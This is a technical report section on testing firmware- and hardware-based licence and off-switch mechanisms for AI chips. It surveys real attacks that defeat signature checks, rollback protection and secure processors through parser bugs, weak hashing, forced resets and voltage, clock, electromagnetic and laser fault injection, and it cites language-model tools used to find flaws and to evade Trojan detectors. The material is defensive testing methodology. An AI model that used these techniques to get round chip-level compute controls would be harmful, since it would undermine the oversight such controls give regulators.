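In a separate contest, HACK@CHES 2026, the best eight of 52 teams had 48 hours to find flaws in an OpenTitan design and demonstrate attacks that exploited them, according to Pressian's *DGIST, 세계 하드웨어 보안 경진대회 준우승...AI로 반도체 취약점 잡았다* (2026), a Korean news report. The runners-up, from the South Korean institute DGIST, combined a language model with two tools of their own. One tool looked for secrets that the circuit failed to erase and for missing security controls, and the other compared the written specification with the code. The team confirmed suspected flaws by simulation and submitted 20 findings on encryption, memory control and random number generation.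 Pressian does not report how many the judges accepted, or how many the team would have found without the language model.

Caliptra, the other design recommended for flexHEG, has had a commercial review. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells an AI-assisted tool for checking chip designs, announced in May that its analysis of more than 300,000 lines of Caliptra's code found 10 critical and over 50 high-priority issues. It described only one class of issue, in which the values encoding the controller's internal states are so close together that a small fault can move the circuit into a protected state. OpenTitan's wider encodings address the same kind of weakness. The announcement is a sales document and contains no demonstrated attack and no confirmation from Caliptra's developers.

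Language models can also help an attacker get past automated reviewers. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), an overview, cites TrojanGYM, a system that kept rewriting circuits until neural networks failed to detect their Trojans. It succeeded 83% of the time. Another system, NetDeTox, evaded detectors of pirated designs 90% of the time. Both results concern detectors that learn from examples, and neither involved a licence check. According to the overview, current language-model tools do not capture how the parts of a large system connect, including parts from different suppliers. This limits their usefulness for testing an AI accelerator, where a tester must also find any path that no block controls.

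Publishing a design lets attackers and defenders analyse it with the same tools. Before production, this favours the defender, who can run the tools first and fix any flaws. Once the chips have shipped, the manufacturer can no longer change the circuit, but an owner can keep searching the published code for flaws with better models every year.

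## Testing firmware, stored state and resets

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs in a chip or circuit board to start and control it. Because manufacturers can replace firmware after a sale, they could add a licence check to AI chips that customers already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes such a scheme and estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could start using it within a year. Testers look hardest for a way to defeat the licence check with software alone, because an owner could copy that software to every chip he has.

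### How a firmware licence works

Each licence in Petrie's scheme is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a number and permits a certain count of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example permits $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip handles a licence as follows:

1. At start-up, the hardware verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run firmware that fails.
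2. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the size of the allowance, and it requires a licence number higher than any it has used before.
3. If it finds no acceptable licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If it finds one, it records the number as used and adds the cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

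Because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, rather than part of the circuit as in Petrie's later design, a manufacturer could replace a compromised key with an update. But an owner who managed to install altered firmware could substitute their own key.

### Three protections and how to check them

The scheme relies on three features that many chips already have. One of them, firmware verification, prevents an owner from installing firmware that lacks the licence check. To test it, a tester alters the firmware image in many small ways, including in its headers and unused space, and confirms that the chip refuses every altered copy. The tester must also check every later stage of start-up, because verifying the first program is little use if that program loads the next one unchecked. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) found this gap on a Supermicro server board. The board's advertised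 root of trust checked the bootloader, the program that starts first, but not the operating-system kernel that the bootloader ran.

Rollback protection prevents an owner from reinstalling an older release that has a known flaw or no licence check. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, which Petrie calls a ratchet, and refuses any release below it. A tester collects every release the manufacturer has ever signed and tries to install each one, both by the normal route and through any recovery mode. Installing new firmware and raising the ratchet may be separate steps, so an owner who takes only the first can still reinstall an older release. Petrie suggests that the chip report its ratchet value in an attestation, a statement about its own condition that it signs with a private key. The tester can check this report on a chip whose true ratchet value is known.

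Secure permanent memory prevents an owner from using a licence twice. If the chip keeps its list of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a licence and then write the old copy back. Signing the list doesn't help, since the old list has a genuine signature too. A tester restores an old copy in the same way, and the chip passes if it still rejects the used licence.

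Petrie's remedy is to record used licences in fuses (one-time-programmable bits), but he expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The meter also loses its remaining cycles whenever the power goes off, so every cold start needs a new licence and another fuse. A data centre that switched its chips off once a week would use up each chip's 100 fuses in less than two years, after which the chips could never accept another licence. A tester who checked only whether chips could run without a licence would miss this failure.

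Petrie infers from a product brief that Nvidia's H100 has all three features, because the brief mentions verified start-up, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. The brief doesn't make clear how much secure memory is free, and it isn't evidence of how well the features resist attack. He suggests that chips without enough secure memory request fresh authorisation at each start, with random data in the request, as his later security blocks do.

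### Reading the code and sending it bad input

A tester with the source code can look for a path that reaches the computing circuits without passing the licence check. The tester also needs to examine the binary, the finished file that the chip runs, since it may differ from the source. Outsiders often have only the binary, and sometimes neither. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023) notes that manufacturers keep the details of processor microcode confidential, which prevents independent auditing. (Microcode is firmware inside a processor that breaks instructions into simpler steps.) Petrie wants auditors and testers with no ties to the manufacturer, because a manufacturer may give priority to keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. He also proposes paying rewards for privately reported flaws.

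In fuzzing, a program sends a device huge numbers of malformed inputs and records how it responds. This can work without documentation. Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, fuzzed finished processors and found undocumented instructions and hardware bugs. For a licensing scheme, the natural target is the parser, the code that reads a licence file and separates its fields. Petrie's rule that the allowance must not be negative shows why. If one part of the firmware stored −1 as a 64-bit number and another part read it as a positive number, the chip would have an allowance of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ cycles, enough for some 340 years.

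A fuzzer can't guess a valid signature, so a chip that checks signatures properly will reject nearly everything the fuzzer sends. Testers therefore need two runs. The first sends malformed, unsigned data to test the code that runs before the signature check. The second sends malformed licences signed with a test key, which tests the code that runs after the check and shows what would happen if an issuer signed a bad licence by mistake. The manufacturer must then remove the test key. Ivanov reports that the latest firmware for one Supermicro board still used test keys for part of its start-up checks, though Supermicro replied that additional checks used production keys.

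Fuzzing usually reveals a bug through a crash, but a disable path can fail without crashing. The tester therefore has to treat any computing without a licence as a failure, even if the chip seems healthy. The same applies in debug modes, which give engineers access to a chip's internals, and recovery modes, which reinstall damaged firmware. The tester enters each mode and checks whether the licence block still holds there and after the chip returns to normal operation.

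### A signature check that needed three repairs

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the server on and off, monitor it and replace its firmware. In January 2025 Supermicro announced fixes for three flaws that Nvidia's security researchers had found in how its controllers checked new firmware. Two were parser errors that let a malformed file run the attacker's code. The third was a logic error in the signature check. Exploiting any of the three required administrator access to the controller.

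The logical mistake was that the firmware file itself contained the list of parts that the signature covered. An attacker could change the list, move the genuine signed parts somewhere harmless in the file and put his own code where the controller would run it. Supermicro's first repair restricted what the list could contain. Ivanov's company, Binarly, got around that repair and found a similar flaw in another product. Supermicro released fixes for both, and Binarly got around those too. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that working patches came in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of releases.

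The first repairs blocked particular forged files but still let the sender influence which parts the controller checked. A tester who only replayed the original attack would have passed these repairs. Testers should therefore try new attacks of the same class after every repair.

In 2025 one of the boards accepted a rollback to older firmware. Binarly's rollback attempts in 2026 failed, but only because the new checks rejected the old files' layout. Supermicro had not changed its signing key, and Ivanov recommends that it should. A future release that relaxed the layout rules might accept the old files again, so a test report should explain why an attack failed. On one of the boards, the new checks ran in the controller's ordinary operating system, where someone with full control of that system might bypass them.

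*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes adding location tracking to AI chip firmware as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and criteria for success. Writing the feature may well be tame, but stopping a determined owner from removing it depends on signature checks like Supermicro's.

### The AMD microcode flaw

AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode updates signed by AMD. Solar Designer's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces an advisory in which Google's security team showed that it could make the processors accept microcode it had written itself. The attack worked on four generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4. It required administrator access to the machine itself, which the machine's owner has but a cloud company's remote customer doesn't.

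To sign a long file, a manufacturer runs it through a hash function, which produces a short digest, and signs the digest. This is safe only if nobody can make a different file with the same digest. In a later post, Solar Designer quotes Google's explanation that AMD had instead used a function designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone with the key could construct a second file with the same digest. Every processor needed the key to check updates, so extracting it from one processor exposed all the others that used it. Google also found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a US government standards document, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

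This was a common-mode flaw. Finding it took expert work, but attacking each further processor then took almost no effort, because the finished attack was a file that an administrator could load. For an owner with thousands of chips, a flaw of this class in a licence check would be about as useful as a copy of the issuer's signing key.

As a demonstration, Google released microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The microcode also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would not rely on it. An attacker could leave out that mark. If a licensing scheme took the random data in its requests from such an instruction, the requests would repeat and the owner could reuse old licences.

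Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. The fix replaced the weak function and put the new check in place before the main processor could load an update. In June 2025 AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). Customers who run protected virtual machines can confirm through attestation that a server has the fix, and a licence issuer could require the same proof before renewing a licence.

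Installing the fix has been slower. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an April notice titled with the researchers' name for the flaw, extends the affected range to Zen 5. It explains that an operating-system update alone isn't enough, because a complete repair needs a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, from each computer's manufacturer. A machine with an old BIOS cannot load the newest microcode, and if its operating system is also out of date, the attempt may leave it with the old microcode stored in the BIOS. AMD responded by letting updated systems fall back to the last compatible version, from October 2025. A faulty update can thus cause a rollback without any attacker.

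An owner who wants to keep the flaw can also refuse to install the fix. Kollenda, in *The Angry Path to Zen*, describes researchers who use unpatched AMD machines to load and study their own microcode. A licensing scheme could pressure such an owner by withholding renewals until he updates, but that works only if the flaw doesn't already let him run without a licence.

The flaw in AMD's processors shows that a large chip company can make this kind of mistake and repeat it through several generations. Those processors are not AI accelerators, and the flaw is not evidence that Nvidia uses a weak hash function.

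### Flaws in the firmware of AI servers

More direct evidence comes from Nvidia's AI servers. The table draws on an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council and on two public vulnerability records, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026). HGX and DGX are Nvidia's multi-GPU server platforms, and Hopper, Blackwell and B300 are generations or models of its chips. The scores are out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

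| Hardware | Weakness | Access needed | Possible result | Score | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper HGX | A BMC administrator could take control of the GPU board's own controller | Administrator of the BMC | Running code, tampering, denial of service | 8.1 | Fixed in 1.6.0 |
| Hopper HGX | GPU firmware allowed writes to an unsupported setting | A customer using the GPU | Denial of service | 6.8 | Fixed in 1.6.0 |
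| Hopper and Blackwell HGX and DGX | GPU firmware allowed an unsafe level of debug access | Local user with low privileges | Denial of service | 4.2 | Affected up to 1.7.1 (Hopper) and 1.2.0 (Blackwell) |
| B300 HGX and DGX | Debug modes could override locks in a microcontroller | High privileges, over a network | Denial of service, data tampering | 5.9 | Affected up to 1.0 |

Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes the same takeover of the GPU board's controller on newer hardware, the GB200, GB300 and B300, where a BMC administrator could again become administrator of the GPU board. On the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, a critical flaw let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip, according to another alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* reports that an update called OTA0 fixed this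 flaw and thirteen others.

None of these records describes a way to load unsigned GPU firmware, and none concerns a licence, since these servers don't have one. A flaw that requires high privileges gets a lower severity score, but a hostile owner has those privileges from the start. A debug mode that overrides locks might warrant a severity score of 5.9 in a normal data centre, but in a licensed chip it could defeat the whole disable path. Anyone who uses published scores to judge such a chip should rescore each flaw with the owner as the attacker.

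### Restarting the chip on purpose

An owner can restart a chip as often as he likes, and the disable path must rebuild its state each time. Testers distinguish four events. A cold start begins with the power fully off. A warm reset restarts the chip while the power stays on, so some memory keeps its contents. A power failure during a write to permanent memory can leave the write half finished. A partial reset restarts one part while the rest keeps running.

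The table gives the safe outcome for each event, assuming the allowance is in memory that loses its contents without power and the record of used licences is in permanent memory.

| Event | Licence valid | Licence expired | New licence being accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | The allowance returns to zero; the chip refuses the old licence and waits for an unused one | The chip stays stopped and refuses the old licence | The chip refuses the licence if it has already marked it as used; otherwise it may accept it once |
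| Warm reset | The chip resumes with the allowance it had, or less | The chip stays stopped, even while it is starting up | The chip adds the allowance once or not at all |
| Power loss during a write | The allowance returns to zero; if the chip can't read its record, it stays stopped | The chip stays stopped and does not treat a damaged record as a blank one | The chip treats a half-marked licence as used |
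| Partial reset | Computing pauses until the licence check is running again, then resumes with the same allowance or less | The chip stays stopped, whichever part restarts | The chip begins the check again and adds the allowance at most once |

Much of this depends on the allowance's starting value. If it starts at zero, as in both of Petrie's designs, a restart leaves the owner with nothing until he presents a new licence, so the path fails closed. If it starts with a week's worth of cycles so that customers can use new chips immediately, an owner who restarts his chips every six days never needs a licence. A short grace period after each start is hardly better. If the chip ran for an hour without a licence and a restart took two minutes, it could work for 60 minutes out of every 62, or about 97% of the time. Long computing jobs regularly save their progress, so many could survive the interruptions.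 If designers want a grace period, the chip should permanently record that the period has been used, so that each chip gets only one.

The order of operations also matters. If the chip adds the new allowance before marking the licence as used, an owner who forces a warm reset between the two steps may keep the allowance and still have an unused licence. If the chip marks the licence first, the worst result is that an honest owner loses one licence to a badly timed power cut. That owner will want a replacement, but the issuer can't easily tell a lost licence from a used one, and generous replacements would encourage other owners to make false claims of power cuts.

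A partial reset, which restarts the security module but not the rest of the chip, tests whether the block works without the module. If the module has to keep sending a "stop" signal, computing may resume while the module restarts, and the owner can restart it repeatedly. The chip should instead be blocked by default and compute only while the module actively allows it. To test this, a tester holds the module in reset and checks whether the rest of the chip can compute.

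Firmware updates need the same treatment. If the chip raises its ratchet before confirming that the new release starts properly, a power cut may leave it with a damaged new release and an old one it no longer accepts. If it never raises the ratchet, the owner can go back to the old release. Testers can interrupt an update after every separate write, because the number of writes is limited, and then add power cuts at random moments to catch half-written bits. If a thousand random cuts produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and an owner who can restart a chip ten thousand times would almost certainly find a failure that common. Faults that an attacker induces during start-up with laboratory instruments need separate experiments.

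### Stolen keys, forged shutdowns and lost connections

If a thief obtained the regulator's private key, the manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key and raise the ratchet, but only if the old public key was not built into the circuit. The update would protect new chips and those of honest owners, who would install it. The thief's customers would not, because forged licences would keep their smuggled chips running indefinitely. The manufacturer's signing key is even more valuable to a thief, because its holder could sign firmware with no licence check. A thief might steal the key or persuade an employee to sign malicious firmware.

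A new public key would also help if the regulator lost its private key, a loss that Petrie warns would permanently disable chips of his later design. The manufacturer would have to supply the new key before the allowances ran out. AMD needed 83 days to get its microcode fix to customers, and many computers still needed a new BIOS after that. Changing a key should be simpler than redesigning a signature check, but AMD's delay suggests that week-long licences might leave little time. The manufacturer could test this in a drill by replacing the key on a group of chips, confirming that they refuse licences signed with the old one, and timing the change.

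An intruder can stop a chip that has a dead-man's switch, even though there is no "off" command to forge. Petrie proposes comparing several usage meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, which deters a hostile owner from tampering. But an intruder who could disturb one meter could use the same defence to stop an honest owner's chip. Repeatedly restarting the chip would also work, since each cold start wastes an allowance and may use up a fuse. The Hopper flaw in the table suggests that even a customer renting a GPU might be able to stop it.

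The BMC gives an intruder a way to restart servers remotely. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 36,872 of these controllers reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds disclosed password hashes before login, and Lava could recover more than 30% of those passwords with common word lists and predictable factory formats. Some of the controllers belonged to GPU providers that had never changed the factory password. The weakness is in the IPMI communication standard and has no patch, so the practical defence is to keep the controllers off the internet and use strong passwords.

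In August 2026 the researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws in such systems from eight vendors, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. The flaws raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an intruder could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to roughly one in three. Some let an attacker log in by skipping or reordering steps of the authentication exchange. A fuzzer that sends only single malformed messages would miss these. Several flaws affected OpenBMC, open-source firmware that different manufacturers share. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post from Moore's company runZero, lists authentication bypasses and privilege escalations in OpenBMC. A hostile owner gains little from these flaws because he already controls his BMCs, but an outsider could use them to stop an honest data centre.

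To test a lost connection, testers disconnect the licence issuer, measure how long the chips keep running, and check whether staff can deliver licences by hand. A data centre with eight weekly licences in reserve can run through an eight-week outage, but it can also keep running for eight weeks after a regulator decides to stop it. Petrie suggests that regulators should demand attested proof that an owner has used its old licences before they issue more. That limits the reserve, but the regulator still has to decide how long a delay it will accept before a stop takes effect.

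### What AI does to the cost of finding flaws

Finding a firmware flaw is a one-off cost that an attacker can spread over all their chips. If it cost $1 million (an invented figure), that would be $100 per chip for an owner with 10,000 chips and $10,000 per chip for an owner with 100. An AI system that cut the cost to a tenth would make little difference to the large owner but could make the attack affordable for the small one.

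It is hard to say whether AI has already cut the cost this much. In October 2026 a critical flaw became public in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use in the firmware that starts servers. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* credits Alex Matrosov of Anthropic, an AI company, and Dan Holmes of Google. Nvidia also credits Matrosov with four flaws in its products, including one that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes as a memory error in the DGX Spark's system firmware, with a score of 8.2. A researcher at an AI company may well use AI tools, but neither TechRadar nor Nvidia credits an AI system with finding any of these flaws, so they aren't evidence that AI has lowered the cost.

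A better test would give the same firmware to skilled testers with and without an AI system, then compare the hours and money each group spent per confirmed flaw. The contest results described earlier don't include that comparison. A laboratory testing a licence check would also need to count false reports, since experts must spend time ruling them out.

The EDK II case shows how little time defenders may have. The finders had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027, but AMI, one of the companies that build on the code, published a description and a fix early. TechRadar had seen no sign of attacks and expected most servers to wait months for the fix, while *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) described an exploit as already in circulation. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI systems that read code well could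 shorten the time between a fix and an attack.

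## Laboratory experiments with voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser faults

A licence check with flawless firmware can still give the wrong result if the circuit running it miscalculates. An owner who can't get past the firmware can put the chip on a bench, disturb it just as the check produces its result, and repeat this until the check passes. Testers do the same and count how often it works.

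### Why a brief disturbance produces a wrong value

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, small memory cells called registers store whatever values are on their inputs. Between ticks, signals travel from one set of registers through logic gates to the next. They have to arrive a little before the next tick, by an interval called the setup time, or the register may store the wrong value. The condition is

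$$t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} \le T_{\text{clk}}$$

In an invented example, a clock cycle lasts 0.59 nanoseconds, the slowest path through the gates takes 0.50 and the setup time is 0.04, which leaves 0.05 nanoseconds to spare. A drop in voltage makes every gate switch more slowly. If it slows them by 15%, the path takes 0.575 nanoseconds and the signal arrives too late. A clock glitch causes the same failure by making one tick come early. If that shortens the cycle to 0.50 nanoseconds, even a signal travelling at normal speed is late. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), treats voltage and clock glitches as one method because experiments found that they produce identical faults.

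A late signal leaves the register with an old or half-finished value. A register that should record "signature invalid" might record "valid". The wrong value may also be an instruction, so the processor misses the jump to its error routine and continues as though the check had passed. Sometimes the voltage reaching a register lies between the levels for 0 and 1, and the register settles on one or the other unpredictably. This is one reason a glitch can work once and then fail a hundred times with the same settings.

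The slowest circuit paths tend to fail first. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the voltage of Intel processors and caused errors in multiplications and encryption instructions, but not in additions or simple logical operations. This helps protect a licence check slightly, because verifying a signature consists largely of multiplications, and a random error in one of them will almost always make the chip reject the licence. The attacker gains more by disturbing the short final step, in which the chip compares two values and acts on the result.

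Faults become more common very quickly as the voltage falls. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a paper on running GPUs below their normal voltage, gives the approximate relation

$$P_{\text{fault}} \approx e^{-\beta (V - V_{\min})}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{\min}$ is the voltage at which the safety margin runs out, and $\beta$ describes how steeply the risk rises. Each equal step down multiplies the chance of a fault by the same factor. On one of the Intel processors that Murdock and colleagues tested, an extra thousandth of a volt was at first enough to make faults about ten times as frequent. A somewhat larger drop crashed the machine. An attacker therefore has to find a narrow range between disturbances that do nothing and disturbances that stop the chip altogether.

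### Electromagnetic pulses and lasers

Changing the supply voltage or the clock affects every circuit that shares it. In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a brief pulse through it, which induces a voltage in the wiring underneath. The disturbance is local, so it may disrupt a security module without affecting the rest of the chip. Researchers think the pulse causes faults partly by delaying signals and partly by interfering directly with how registers capture values.

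Laser light releases electric charge in the silicon and can change a single bit. The attacker must open the chip's package first, which takes skill and can ruin the sample. The table gives the survey's estimates of equipment cost and success rate.

| Method | Area affected | Preparation | Equipment | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Everything on the same supply or clock | Connect equipment to the board | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
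| Electromagnetic pulse | A small region | Place a coil near the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | Down to a single bit on some chips | Open the package | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

The methods are probably ranked correctly by cost and precision, but their success rates are a poor basis for comparison because each comes from a single experiment on a different target. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised clock glitch that succeeded 75% of the time under the best conditions, more than fifty times the rate in their table. A success rate depends on the chip, the decision being attacked and the set-up as well as the method, so it can't be carried over to an AI chip.

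Costs vary as much within a method as between methods. The first laser experiment caused random faults with a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. At the other extreme, researchers have aimed a million-dollar X-ray beam at a single transistor.

Lasers lose some of their precision on recent chips. Experiments found that lasers could change single bits on chips with 90- and 45-nanometre features, though with some limitations at the smaller size. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres of silicon, or roughly 100 per square micrometre. An ordinary laser spot is at least about a micrometre wide, so a shot at dense logic would disturb dozens of transistors. That might crash the circuit more often than it caused the error an attacker wanted. It might also hit two redundant copies of a register at once if they were side by side, so the distance between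 copies matters as well as their number.

### How a campaign runs

In a fault-injection campaign, the tester first chooses which of the chip's decisions to attack. For a licensed chip, this might be the final comparison in the signature check, the step that loads a new allowance, or the test for whether the allowance has reached zero. The tester then installs an expired or forged licence, so the chip should refuse to compute. A control program repeatedly restarts the chip, applies one disturbance and records what happens. It varies the disturbance's timing, strength and duration, and also its position if the tester is using a coil or a laser.

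Each trial has one of four outcomes. The chip may refuse the licence as usual, which means the disturbance had no effect. It may crash and need a restart. It may detect the disturbance and raise an alarm. Or it may start computing, which means the attack succeeded. Testers also have to check what the computing circuits do after a crash, because if a path fails open, crashing the security module is enough for the attack to succeed.

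The counts of failed trials are useful too. If nearly every trial has no effect, the disturbance may be too weak to test anything, and if nearly every trial ends in a crash, it is too strong. A small number of trials between these extremes is more informative than a much larger number outside them, but readers can't tell which range was tested if a report gives only the number of successes.

The tester also needs a positive control, a target that the equipment is known to defeat. The simplest is a sample of the same chip with the protections switched off. If the attack fails on that sample too, its failure on the protected chip shows only that the equipment was badly set up. If an attack works on average once in 1,000 trials, 3,000 trials on the unprotected sample give a 95% chance of at least one success.

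### The attack on AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which checks firmware at startup and protects the keys to encrypted virtual machines. Its job resembles that of the guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposals, which makes it one of the closest tested counterparts to a security module in an AI chip. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a voltage attack on it.

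At start-up, code in the processor's read-only memory loads a public key from a separate memory chip and checks the key's hash against stored values. If the key passes, the processor uses it to verify the rest of the firmware. The researchers replaced AMD's key with their own and signed their own firmware with the matching private key. Normally the processor rejects such a key and stops, but a glitch during the check sometimes made it accept the key and run their firmware.

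They attacked this decision partly because it comes so early. Each attempt took only about three seconds, and after a failure they could reset the machine and try again without losing anything. A single success gave them control of all the firmware the processor loaded afterwards. A tester looking for the weakest point in an off-switch could likewise ask which decision an owner can retry fastest, and which one gives the owner the most control when it goes wrong.

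The attack required physical access to the server and some soldering on its motherboard. The special equipment cost about $42: $30 for a small controller board and $12 for a device that rewrites memory chips. The table gives results for one processor from each of three generations, first for all settings and then for the narrow range the researchers finally used.

| Generation | All trials | Successes | Rate | Trials in final range | Successes | Rate |
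|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 110,382 | 144 | 0.130% | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
| Zen 2 | 15,459 | 17 | 0.11% | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 486,695 | 170 | 0.035% | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

The equipment could make more than 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision, so even these low success rates meant fairly short waits. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Dividing trials by successes would suggest about 27 and 41 minutes, but successes came unevenly over time, so any average is only a rough guide. The first success took less than six hours to find on each processor.

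Six successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Zen 3 in the final range is about 0.05% to 0.28%, which overlaps with the interval for Zen 1. Zen 3's overall rate may be lower because of how many trials used poor settings rather than because the chip is stronger, so the table is only weak evidence that AMD's newer processors resisted the attack better.

For a licensing scheme, the secrets that the researchers extracted after the glitch may matter more than the success rate. The processor derives its attestation keys from these secrets, and with those from the Zen 3 chip the researchers could derive valid keys for every possible firmware version. An owner with such a secret could run old firmware and sign a statement that it was new, which would deceive an issuer that required proof of an update before renewing a licence. The secret is different in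 every chip, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction for each chip he wanted to misreport.

AMD could not repair the attacked code in processors already sold, because it is in read-only memory. The company acknowledged the findings but declined to give an official statement on the attack. *faulTPM* (2023) later applied the method to AMD's Ryzen processors for personal computers, including one in a Lenovo laptop, where the researchers could attach their equipment without soldering.

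In the AMD study, the servers' Secure Processor and main computing cores had separate voltage regulators, so the researchers could disturb the Secure Processor without disturbing the cores. This suggests that a large, complicated processor may not protect a small security module inside it. Whether an AI accelerator would be easier or harder to attack depends on details like this, which a tester can establish before attempting any glitches.

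### What a long run of failures proves

The AMD campaigns ended in success. A manufacturer hopes for a report with no successes at all, and the meaning of such a report depends on the number of trials. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run would be surprising. Taking 5% as the limit gives

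$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No success in 100 trials is therefore consistent with a success rate of 3%, and no success in 100,000 trials with a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At the lower rate, an attacker making one trial a second would succeed about every nine hours, or about every 29 hours at the slower pace of the AMD experiments. An owner could therefore break the chip over a weekend even if the report truthfully said that 100,000 attacks had failed.

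Stronger claims take a lot of bench time. A tester needs three million trials without a success to bring the limit down to one in a million, which takes about 104 days at three seconds per trial. Ten benches with ten samples would finish in about ten days.

The calculation also covers only the mixture of settings that the tester tried. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of timing and strength, and the tester spreads 100,000 trials evenly over them, ten for each. If only ten combinations work, and each succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, then only 100 of the trials could have succeeded, and the chance that all of them fail is about 90%. The limit of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ is correct for an attacker who picks settings at random, but an attacker who has found a good combination succeeds at 33 times that rate. A useful report therefore shows how the tester distributed the trials and searched for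 promising settings.

Another weakness is that trials may not be independent. In the AMD study, successes came in clusters, and the researchers warned against using their rates to predict the longest time an attack might take. They don't explain the clusters, but some condition was presumably drifting, possibly temperature. Murdock and colleagues found that a warmer Intel processor made errors at a smaller voltage drop than a cooler one. Two samples of the same model also crashed at a much smaller drop than a third. If a tester runs 100,000 trials on one chip in one cool room, many of them repeat the same experiment, so the real uncertainty is larger than $3/n$. Spreading the same effort across ten chips, on different days and at different temperatures, would give a more trustworthy figure.

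### Faults caused by software

Processors constantly adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy, and many let privileged software change these settings. Software can then cause the fault, so an owner doesn't need a bench and a technician for every chip. He can copy a program to all his servers, and an intruder may be able to run it from another country.

Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKSCREW*, first showed the danger on a phone, the Nexus 6. Its main processor has a protected area called TrustZone that ordinary software, including the operating system, should not be able to influence. They extracted an encryption key from TrustZone by running the processor too fast in short bursts. They also got past a signature check and ran their own program there. This second result is more relevant to a disable path, because a licence check is also a signature check.

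Murdock and colleagues used voltage faults in a similar attack on SGX, the Intel processor feature that creates protected areas called enclaves, and reported it to Intel in June 2019. The attack needs administrator rights but no physical access, and it recovered a complete encryption key in a couple of minutes. They also wrote an example program that decides which other programs may run by looking up their authors in an approved list. A faulty multiplication made the example program look in memory that the attacker controlled and could fill with any entry. This worked reliably only with an unusually long list, of about 530,000 entries, so a small licence check would not necessarily have the same weakness. *V0LTpwn* (2019) describes a separate attack of the same kind, which worked on several Intel processors despite their built-in measures for detecting and correcting errors.

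Intel responded with a microcode update that disabled this way of lowering the voltage and let remote customers confirm that it was off. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) then showed another way to change the voltage on a Supermicro server. Its management controller (BMC) could send commands to the chip that regulates the processor's voltage, and Intel's update did not cover that connection. Someone with administrator rights on the server could use the controller without knowing its password.

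Faults occurred in 194 of 253 automated tests run over about nine hours. In 66 tests (26%), the faulty result could be used to recover a secret signing key. That is more than a hundred times the success rate on AMD's Secure Processor, but the two figures measure different things. Each Supermicro test gave many chances for a fault, because the researchers lowered the voltage gradually until something went wrong. They also needed only a suitable error somewhere in a long calculation, whereas making a chip accept a false key or licence requires a particular error at a particular moment. Petrie's basic security block holds no secret key, so only an attack that makes it accept a false key or licence would threaten it.

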